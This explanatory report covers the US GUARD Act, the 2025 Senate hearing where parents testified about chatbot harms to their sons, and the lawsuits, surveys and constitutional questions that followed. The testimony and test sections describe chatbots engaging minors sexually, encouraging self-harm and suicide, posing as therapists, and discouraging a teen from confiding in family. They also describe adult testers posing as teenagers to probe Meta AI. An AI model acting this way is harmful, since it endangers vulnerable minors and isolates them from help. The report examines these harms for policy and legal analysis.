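# The GUARD Act and the Senate hearing on AI chatbots and children

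## What did parents tell the Senate in September 2025, and how far does other evidence support them?

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a US Senate bill that would bar people under 18 from AI companions and require chatbot providers to verify their users' ages. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it on 28 October 2025. Six weeks earlier, three parents had told a Senate subcommittee about sons who died or suffered serious harm after months of talking to chatbots.

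An AI chatbot is software that takes open-ended input and generates replies that nobody has fully written in advance. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with its user, as a friend, say, or a romantic partner. Character.AI exists for this purpose: its users create and talk to characters, some fictional and some modelled on real people. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general assistant, but it can end up in the same role. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, explained to the subcommittee how that happens. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, classes a general assistant as a companion whenever people turn to it for emotional support. The features that encourage them to do so are mundane: the software writes "I", describes feelings, agrees a great deal and ends its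 replies with another question. (The GUARD Act gives the term a legal definition of its own.)

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs, held the hearing on 16 September 2025. Five witnesses testified under oath: the three parents, Torney, and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. Hawley had invited the companies, and had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally, but no company representative came. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), therefore contains no opponent's challenge to the testimony. All seven senators present were sympathetic, and none tested the parents' accounts.

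### The three families

Two of the three boys died and the third is alive, though some press accounts say that all three died. Even Senator Josh Hawley's office wrote of "several parents who lost their children to suicide" in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

A woman from East Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, described what happened to her son, who has autism. He downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store listed it for ages 12 and up. Within months, she testified, he was having daily panic attacks, had stopped eating and washing, had lost 20 pounds and had begun to harm himself for the first time. The family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media. Doe found conversations on his phone in which, by her account, the app's characters drew him into sexual exchanges, encouraged self-harm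 and described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

Hawley put some of these messages on posters. In one, a character blames the parents for the boy's injuries. In another, the boy writes that he will show his mother the scars, and the reply discourages him. Doe said that the first messages about self-harm dated from exactly when she first saw cuts on his arm. She recalled that when she took him to a psychologist, she was told that a chatbot isn't real. By the time of the hearing, he had spent six months in residential treatment under constant watch.

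Doe also testified that Character.AI had forced her claim into private arbitration, relying on terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that cap the company's liability at $100. Hawley restated this as an offer of $100, Doe agreed, and other senators repeated it. But a liability cap is not a settlement offer, and Character.AI told the news site Ars Technica after the hearing that it had never offered Doe $100.

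Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, testified about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at the age of 14. She said Character.AI chatbots engaged him in sexual role play and presented themselves as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he wrote about suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him that it was software and that he needed to talk to a person. In the last exchange she knows of, minutes before his death, he asked about coming "home" to the character, and the chatbot urged him to. Garcia said she had not been able to read his final words because the company called them trade secrets. Character.AI told Ars Technica that it had not denied her access to his chats.

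Matthew Raine, from Orange County, California, lost his son Adam to suicide in April 2025. Adam was 16 and used ChatGPT, which his parents thought was a study tool. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) describes a homework helper that became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". By his count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. When Adam mentioned being close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it.

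ChatGPT also gave Adam hotline information. Raine's written statement calls it "cursory", and Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that it had appeared a number of times. In its November 2025 answer to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Raine objects that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with Adam after giving him the hotline information.

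The parents asked for different things, and only Garcia's request came close to the GUARD Act. She told Senator Katie Britt that age verification should keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, which goes further than a ban on companions, and that companies should have to release their research. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before AI products reach children, and for a right to sue in open court. In his prepared remarks, Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam used. When Britt asked what Congress or the companies should do, he called parental controls the bare minimum and said he would not want even a 20-year-old to get replies like those Adam received. He later told Klobuchar that chatbots should refuse to discuss suicide with minors at all, and he questioned why young people need AI companionship.

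The two experts also disagreed. Torney wanted age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors, and he asked Congress to leave state laws alone. In his answer to Britt, Prinstein asked for measures short of a ban: frequent reminders that AI is not human, a rule against chatbots calling themselves therapists, limits on the use of children's data, and clarity about who is liable.

### The lawsuits since the hearing

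In October 2024, Garcia had sued Character.AI's parent company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men that August in a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of Character.AI's technology. On 7 January 2026, the parties agreed to settle. They announced a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims" in a filing quoted in Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The terms are secret, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. The federal court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

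Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants settled four other cases. One of the settled cases in Nolan's account concerns a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and presented murdering his parents as reasonable retaliation for screen limits. That closely matches Doe's testimony, although Nolan does not name the family. The settlements do not establish whether the allegations are true, and no court has ruled on that question.

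In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 and introduce age verification. Lawyers for the families worried about how the company would carry this out, and about teenagers who had come to depend on the characters and would suddenly lose them.

A year later, on 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. The lawsuits were only part of the company's own explanation, which starts with high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). On 4 November the bankruptcy court approved rules for a sale, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*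 (2026). In early December, the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval. The service is to continue, and the company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s.

The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, is still open. It alleges wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that its product caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the company published a post about its safeguards the same day the family sued. In the post, OpenAI conceded that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is the pattern Raine describes. By the time of the hearing,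 the company was also planning parental controls, including hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT and restrictions on conversations about suicide, according to Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025).

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits over harm to adults and children. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last years. Judge Ethan P. Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court did not approve a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs until August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product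 liability cases*, 2026).

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the central charge is that the company made false claims about safety, particularly to parents. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, announced new private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

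### Three in four teens

Torney told the senators that three in four teenagers use AI companions and that only 37 percent of parents know their children use AI. Both figures have since been widely repeated, and both need explanation.

The first figure is rounded from 72 percent, which comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Michael Robb and Supreet Mann of Common Sense Media. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for them in April and May 2025. Robb and Mann described companions to the respondents as something like digital friends or characters they could talk to at any time. The description included Character.AI, and also ChatGPT if someone used it as a companion, but excluded homework helpers and assistants that only answer questions.

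On that definition, 72 percent of teens had used a companion at least once, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 percent used one daily. Roughly one in three used companions for social interaction or relationships. Keesing and Sunderland (2025) cited both this figure and the 72 percent in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* the day before the hearing. The 72 percent includes teenagers who tried a character once out of curiosity, whose experience was very different from that of the boys whose parents testified.

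Other surveys suggest that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 teenagers that autumn about chatbots of every kind, and 64 percent said they used them, a smaller share than had told Robb and Mann they had used a companion. Only 9 percent used Character.AI. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew reported that 16 percent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Common Sense counted anyone who had ever tried a companion and described companions broadly, so both sets of numbers can be right. But the 12 percent figure is probably closer to the kind of use that worried the parents, and it still amounts to millions of teenagers.

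The 37 percent figure comes from a different Common Sense survey, published in 2024, about generative AI in general. Torney's written statement footnotes the two figures separately, but Torney gave them together when speaking, and Britt restated them as a single finding that three in four children were using "this" while 37 percent of parents were aware.

### The tests on Meta AI

Common Sense Media also tested the products, together with a mental health lab at Stanford Medicine. The tests that drew most attention at the hearing were of Meta AI, the assistant inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Testers opened accounts as 14-year-olds and talked to it about self-harm, eating disorders, sex and other risks. Torney reported that Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five, even when the prompts were plainly about suicide or self-harm. In one conversation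 it joined in planning a shared suicide. In another, a tester described a month of severe food restriction and got a list of weight-loss influencers to follow. Meta AI also brought up suicide plans again, unprompted, in later conversations.

*The Washington Post* reviewed the tests and reproduced many of the results. Meta has repeatedly said that it fixed the problems, but Common Sense testers were still getting harmful replies on 12 September, four days before the hearing. When asked about an earlier press report on sexual conversations with minors, a Meta spokesperson had called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Senator Marsha Blackburn read out that quote with some anger.

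The spokesperson was partly right. Adults wrote these prompts to find failures, and Torney's testimony does not give the number of conversations behind "one in five", so we cannot use the tests to estimate how often a real 14-year-old gets such a reply. But the tests do show what happens when a teenager's account sends an explicit message about suicide, and real teenagers write such messages, as they did in the Raine and Setzer cases.

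The problem extended beyond Meta. The teen version of Google's Gemini and ChatGPT 5 both responded enthusiastically when testers described symptoms of psychosis. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenage health crises and found that companion apps responded appropriately far less often than general assistants. This supports the parents' view of companion apps in particular, though Adam Raine was using a general assistant.

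### What research on minors has found

Prinstein made the developmental argument. The brain regions that respond to social reward mature early in adolescence, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, is not fully mature until the mid-twenties. A chatbot that praises and agrees at any hour strengthens the craving for social reward without requiring any restraint. Time with it also takes teenagers away from their peers, with whom they learn to handle disagreement. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025) can draw on decades of research about adolescents and their peers, but much less about chatbots. Prinstein admits in a footnote that several of the papers he cites are preprints or preliminary data.

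Some of his citations only weakly support his claims. He told the senators that science shows many young people now trust AI more than their parents or teachers. In the written version, he calls this "emerging research" and cites a study of social media use and mental health and a set of recommendations for parents and early childhood educators. Neither title suggests that the work measured trust in AI. He also said that adolescents who use AI for companionship are consistently lonelier and in worse mental health, but the source he cites is an unpublished manuscript whose title refers to young adults.

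The findings on loneliness are mixed. Prinstein reports that some studies of adults show companions easing loneliness in the short term, while other studies, which followed people over time, suggest that companions deepen it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024), is the best-known source for the benefit. Torney cites the same paper as an example of what companies claim, and calls the claim "false and dangerous". That goes too far, because the paper did find a short-term benefit in adults, though nobody has shown that it holds for a 14-year-old over a year.

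Teenagers themselves report benefits. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39 percent of companion users said they had applied social skills practised with a companion in real life, and 80 percent spent more time with friends than with companions. A third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those found it helpful. That figure measures satisfaction, and a chatbot that agrees with everything would also score well. Adam Raine might have called the advice helpful too, for most of the months he used a chatbot.

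### Cause and frequency

Senator Richard Durbin asked each parent what the first sign of trouble had been. Doe and Garcia each described a son who withdrew to his room and lost interest in family life, and Raine described a son who began to avoid him. Prinstein then said that some of these would be early signs of depression. A depressed teenager may withdraw and turn to a chatbot, a chatbot may draw a teenager away from people and into depression, or the two may reinforce each other. These possibilities look much alike from the outside, and a survey showing that teenagers who use companион chatbots are lonelier can't distinguish between them either.

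A single case can give somewhat better evidence of cause when the chat logs survive. Doe's is the strongest, because by her account there was no earlier self-harm, and the messages that introduced the idea coincide with the first injuries. In the Raine case, the two sides disagree about Adam's state of mind before he first used ChatGPT, and a court may have to decide. Whichever side is right, if the logs are as the parents quote them, products open to minors produced sexual messages and messages that discouraged suicidal boys from confiding in their families, for months and without any adult hearing of it. One can call that a defect without knowing how many people it has harmed. Blumenthal similarly compared the chatbots to a car with bad brakes.

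Garcia said that her son's case was neither rare nor isolated, and Torney called the known cases the tip of the iceberg. They may be right, but no one has measured how many such cases there are. The growing number of lawsuits is a poor guide, because it depends on publicity and on how actively lawyers look for clients.

Raine's statement cites an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Altman started from the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week and took a tenth of them, because he reckoned that a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT. The result would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so it gives some idea of how many people in danger the company could reach but can't show how many it has hurt or helped.

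Prinstein (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein*, told senators that his first priority for better evidence is research that follows varied groups of children for many years. He thought the most powerful studies would link records of chatbot use, with the users' consent, to health and school outcomes. The companies hold those records, but outsiders can still test the products by posing as teenagers. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, pointed out that doing so breaches the terms of service of nearly every major platform. He rated OpenAI and Google as highly cooperative with his organisation's assessments, and Meta and Character.AI as among the least cooperative.

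## What would the GUARD Act require?

The GUARD Act has two versions, and people often describe the wrong one. Hawley filed the first (the introduced text) on 28 October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a complete rewrite (the reported text) on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. The reported text now awaits a Senate vote. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions, with the introduced text struck through.

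| | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Every AI chatbot | AI companions only |
| Test for an AI companion | The purpose of its design | Its behaviour |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
| Who can commit the offences | Anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes one publicly available |
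| Whom the suicide and violence offence protects | Users of any age | Minors |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's subpoena power | Included | Removed |

### The definition of an AI companion

The bill defines a chatbot much as people ordinarily would, but excludes only software whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and that cannot respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. The bill does not define a contextualized reply. Since nearly everything a chatbot writes depends on context, the narrow-purpose requirement will probably determine in most cases whether software is excluded.

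To be an AI companion in the legal sense, a chatbot must behave "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". It must also fit at least one of two descriptions:

- It persistently responds in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to them, or it takes part in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures.
- It has a persistent identity, persona or character, and it presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

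The introduced text covered any chatbot that gave human-like responses and was designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A company could have argued that it designed its product for something else. That argument is much weaker under the reported text, which bases coverage on what the chatbot does.

A romantic role-play character of the kind Megan Garcia described clearly meets the bill's definition of an AI companion. It simulates a relationship, expresses affection and keeps up a persona. Labeling the character as fictional would not exempt it, because presenting itself as a fictional character is part of the definition.

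A homework tutor with a name and a cartoon face is a less clear case. Its persistent persona may well make it a fictional character, but explaining fractions does not simulate a relationship. The tutor might also greet a child every afternoon for a year, remember her bad days and tell her it is proud of her. The bill sets no threshold for when such behavior amounts to a relationship. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, objects that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. The worry seems justified for therapy, which consists largely of emotional disclosures. A tutor's maker can avoid the problem more easily by limiting the software to schoolwork. If the tutor cannot discuss anything else, it may not even be a chatbot under the bill.

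Critics of the bill also worry about customer service bots, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A bot that can only track parcels probably falls outside the bill. One built on a general model, able to chat about anything, is a chatbot, but arranging a refund does not make it a companion. A harder case is a customer who writes to cancel the phone contract of a father who has just died, mentions their grief, and receives a sympathetic reply. That single exchange could count as a simulated emotional interaction if the word "sustained" applies only to the relationship and not to the interaction. The grammar also allows the word to apply to both, and a court would have good reason to prefer that reading, because the other would make every polite bot a companion.

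ChatGPT, as Matthew Raine described it, is even harder to classify. His son's conversations with it were full of emotional disclosures and fit the first description well. But the definition applies to "an artificial intelligence chatbot", and it is unclear whether this means the whole product or the product as it behaves with one user.

On the first reading, ChatGPT is an AI companion because some people confide in it, so no minor could use it, even for algebra. This would ban children from one of the best-known chatbots, though ITIF notes that Hawley maintains the bill does not ban them from chatbots. On the second reading, OpenAI could keep its teenage users if it prevented ChatGPT from serving as their confidant.

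Committees often explain choices like these in a written report, but this one filed none, according to *GUARD Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The Attorney General could issue regulations, but they could not impose any requirement that the bill does not expressly authorise. That would leave much of the uncertainty to the courts.

### Accounts, age checks and the ban

The Act's duties apply to anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to end consumers. These providers must require every user of an AI companion to have an account. On the day the Act takes effect, they must freeze all existing companion accounts and may restore one only after verifying that its owner is an adult, so adults who refuse the check also lose access. New users must pass the same check when they sign up. Providers must also re-verify users periodically, but the bill sets no interval.

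Providers can rely on:

- government identification, or another form of identification that authentic documents support
- age information held by a bank or card issuer, an operating system provider or an app store, if it comes from such identification
- "any other commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether someone is an adult.

The last item may allow software that estimates age from a face, although the bill does not mention it. Any method must work with "reasonable certainty", alone or in combination with others. Entering a birth date or ticking a box is not enough by itself. A provider also cannot infer that a user is an adult because they share a device or internet address with one. The introduced text would have required every user to go through every check a provider used. The rewrite dropped that rule, so a provider can offer users a choice of checks.

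The provider may collect only the minimum data needed for the check and for compliance. It must encrypt the data in transit and may not sell or share them. It may keep them only as long as reasonably necessary to verify adult status or "maintain compliance". The latter phrase gives companies some latitude, because a provider that must re-verify users and answer to the Attorney General has a reason to keep records. The rewrite extends these limits to outside verification firms. It also bars providers from hiring firms with close ties to "covered nations", which defence law defines as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

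If the age check determines that a user is a minor, the provider must bar that user from every AI companion it offers. Parents cannot consent to an exception. The ban covers only users whom the check identifies as minors, so a provider does not violate it if a sound process mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult.

None of this obliges people to prove their age before using an ordinary chatbot, although many descriptions of the bill say that it does. Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, both reported that all chatbots would have to verify ages. *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, a supporters' campaign page on VoterVoice, repeats the claim. All three describe the bill as introduced. The mistake is easy to make because the bill's official title still refers to age verification by "artificial intelligence chatbots".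 The announcement by Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), does not clear this up, because its list of what the bill would do leaves out age checks.

In practice, though, the two texts may differ less than they seem to. When a company checks a user's age at sign-up, it can't yet know whether the user will go from asking for help with schoolwork to confiding in the chatbot, as Adam Raine did. A company that fears its general assistant might count as a companion could check everyone, or it could make the assistant avoid emotional conversations with users it has not verified.

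### Notices to all users

Some duties apply to every public chatbot and to users of all ages. At the start of each conversation, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI system and not a human. It may not claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks. It also may not present itself as a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, which Garcia said Character.AI's chatbots did with her son. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, describes the notices as a duty for AI companions, but the reported text applies them to every public chatbot.

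The chatbot must also tell users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional. It must give this notice at the start and then "at reasonably regular intervals".

The rewritten bill no longer requires a chatbot to remind users every 30 minutes that it is not human. Prinstein had asked the senators for frequent reminders of this kind. The chatbot must keep repeating that it is no substitute for a doctor, but it has to disclose that it is not a person only once per conversation. The bill does not define when a conversation begins, so someone who returns to the same thread every night for months might see that notice only once.

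### The two criminal offences

The offences also cover every public chatbot, so a prosecutor would not need to show that ChatGPT is an AI companion. The defendant would be the person or company that made the chatbot available.

One offence applies when a chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or obscene material, or erotically describes or simulates either to them. It also applies when a chatbot gives a minor certain erotic material, including material based on obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The word "erotically" presumably excludes sex education and medical answers.

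The introduced text focused on what a chatbot might get a minor to do, including making or sending sexual images, while the rewrite focuses on what the chatbot itself does. So it no longer expressly mentions a chatbot that asks a child for such images, though a prosecutor might argue that the chatbot "engages" the child in sexually explicit conduct.

The other offence applies where a chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out homicide or imminent unlawful violence. The introduced text used the verbs "encourages, promotes, or coerces" and covered users of any age. Because the offence now covers only minors, it would not reach the cases in the current lawsuits that concern adults. The new verbs are also harder to prove. By Raine's account, ChatGPT asked Adam not to leave his family a sign. A jury could easily find that ChatGPT encouraged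 suicide by doing so, but might hesitate to find that it induced suicide.

For either offence, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the chatbot did these things to minors or acted with reckless disregard for that fact, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An honest failure to foresee the problem is not a crime. Outside testing could therefore become important evidence, because a company that receives results like Common Sense Media's on Meta AI and changes nothing will struggle to plead ignorance.

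The introduced version of the sexual offence required only that the defendant know of, or recklessly disregard, a *risk* that the chatbot would solicit minors. In the reported text, the chatbot must actually engage in the conduct. It is still unclear how specific the company's knowledge has to be. Every developer of a large chatbot knows that it will sometimes misbehave, and if that general knowledge were enough, the mental-state requirement would rule out very few cases.

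### Penalties and enforcement

Each offence carries a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term. The US Attorney General can bring a civil suit for breaches of the account, age-check, notice and ban duties. The court can order the company to comply and pay restitution, and can impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation. K-12 Dive still gave the old figure of $100,000 for the criminal fines.

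The bill does not define what counts as one violation. It provides only that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation". Suppose a provider fails to freeze 1,000 companion accounts on the day the Act takes effect. If each account is a violation, the maximum penalty is $250 million (1,000 × $250,000). If the whole lapse is one violation, the maximum is $250,000, very little for a large AI company.

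State attorneys general can sue over the same civil duties, but only for an injunction, so they could stop a practice but not collect money under the Act. The rewrite also removed their power to sue over the criminal provisions. The bill gives families no right to sue, and nothing in it would free a parent from an arbitration clause like the one Character.AI used against Jane Doe. The Raines are suing under other law.

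The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, existing companion accounts would freeze on 29 June 2027.

### The bill's progress through Congress

The bill began with six sponsors: Hawley, Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. By May 2026, Hawley had 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22-0 for the bill, and its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) shows that members adopted Hawley's rewrite by unanimous consent. At the same meeting, they split 12-10 along party lines on three nominees.

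Hawley told reporters that the bill had survived a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". According to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, he demanded that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, hold an immediate floor vote, and threatened to force one if necessary. Blumenthal was more cautious and warned the committee that the bill was "not across the finish line". On 11 May the bill went onto the Senate's legislative calendar as No. 406. This makes it eligible for debate but does not oblige the leadership to schedule any.

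In the House, Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8623, on the day of the committee vote. They used the old wording, so the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) still requires accounts and age checks for every chatbot, reminders every half hour and fines of up to $100,000. Descriptions of "the GUARD Act" that include those provisions are therefore accurate for the House bill. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and BillTrack50's *US HR8623* records no further action. Both chambers would have to pass identical text before it could go to the president.

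There is no sign that the Senate has taken up the bill since May. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a different AI bill, S. 2938, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action on AI before a recess lasting past Election Day. None of the floor agreements in the U.S. Senate's *Calendar of Business* (2026) for 15 September concerned the GUARD Act. According to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery, the Senate planned only pro forma sessions, at which it does no business, from 5 October to 5 November. The Gallery lists votes on nominations and a stopgap spending measure for Monday 7 December.

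The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. The committee's unanimous vote would not carry over. A sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and it would normally go back through committee. Hawley's term runs until 2031 and Blumenthal's until 2029, so either could do this. Before this Congress ends, they could try to attach the text to a larger bill or ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

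## Is a ban with age checks a sound way to protect minors?

The sponsors support a ban because they believe everything milder has failed. Jane Doe's family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, but her son still spent months with chatbot characters she knew nothing about. Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the companies, in a letter published by his office, that controls often seemed "either nonexistent or unworkable".

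They also argue that companies profit from attachment. Hawley opened the hearing by calling profit the companies' only motive, and Garcia cited reports that Character.AI's users spend more than two hours a day on average with its chatbots. RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence that endorsed the bill, says companion chatbots mimic empathy, affection and trust, which wears down a child's boundaries. A company has little reason to make its chatbots less affectionate if affection keeps users coming back.

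Voluntary measures also came late. Character.AI added parental controls in response to lawsuits, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Meta dropped an internal policy permitting provocative chatbot behaviour after Reuters exposed it, The Washington Times (2025) reported. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Blumenthal told the Judiciary Committee in April 2026. More than 400 parents wrote to the committee before its vote, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

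This history is good evidence that companies act under pressure, but weaker evidence that only a ban will work. The parental controls Doe used limited her son's devices but did not show her what the characters were writing to him. A control that showed her those messages might have worked better.

### Free speech

American courts review laws that restrict speech at different levels of strictness. Strict scrutiny normally applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that does not burden protected speech needs only a rational basis, which is easy to show.

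In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a 6-3 majority, reasoned that a state may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them because they have no right to see it, and that an age check burdens adults only incidentally. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law satisfied it.

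In August 2026, Senator Ted Cruz cited the ruling to defend a bill about pornography rather than the GUARD Act, in remarks printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The ruling's reasoning would most help the GUARD Act's sexual offence. It is much harder to apply to the ban on companions, because a character that asks a 15-year-old about her chemistry test and says it missed her is not obscene, even for minors.

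For that kind of speech, the closer precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that minors have First Amendment rights of their own and that a state has no general power to shield them from ideas. The Court applied strict scrutiny and dismissed California's psychological studies because they showed a correlation between games and aggression but not causation. Most of the survey research on companions has the same weakness, so the government would do better to rely on the chat logs.

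Justice Samuel Alito agreed only with the result in *Brown*, and he warned against assuming that new interactive technology is just like older media. Defenders of the GUARD Act could build on that warning, because a companion chatbot can remember what a particular child confided and respond to her, which a novel can't do even if it contains all the same sentences.

Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Character.AI argued that it does when asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. But she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, and a company fighting a ban on users would probably make the same argument. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review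 her decision.

ITIF predicts that the GUARD Act would fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not neutral about content. The point about content looks right if chatbot output is speech, since the legal definition of a companion depends partly on whether replies suggest "affection or attachment".

Both versions of the GUARD Act prepare for a court challenge by including a finding that protecting children from these products is "a compelling governmental interest", a phrase taken from the strict scrutiny test. The reported text narrows the finding from chatbots to companions. A court would consider the finding but decide for itself whether the interest is compelling. The finding also does not address whether a milder law would be enough, and a challenger could point to the CHATBOT Act as an example.

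The rewrite also added a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the Act in force if a court strikes down one provision or one application of it. A judge could then block the ban for general assistants but leave it in place for romantic characters. Even if a court struck down the whole ban, the notices and criminal offences could stay in force.

### Privacy and accuracy

The longest critique by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, addressed the bill as introduced, which required age checks for every chatbot. EFF warned that the checks would create stores of identity documents that hackers could steal and would let companies link conversations to named people. Some people, including survivors of abuse and undocumented immigrants, might avoid chatbots altogether. Periodic re-verification increases the privacy risks because companies must either keep the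 sensitive data or collect it again.

Identity documents collected for age checks can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Users had submitted the documents to appeal decisions about their age.

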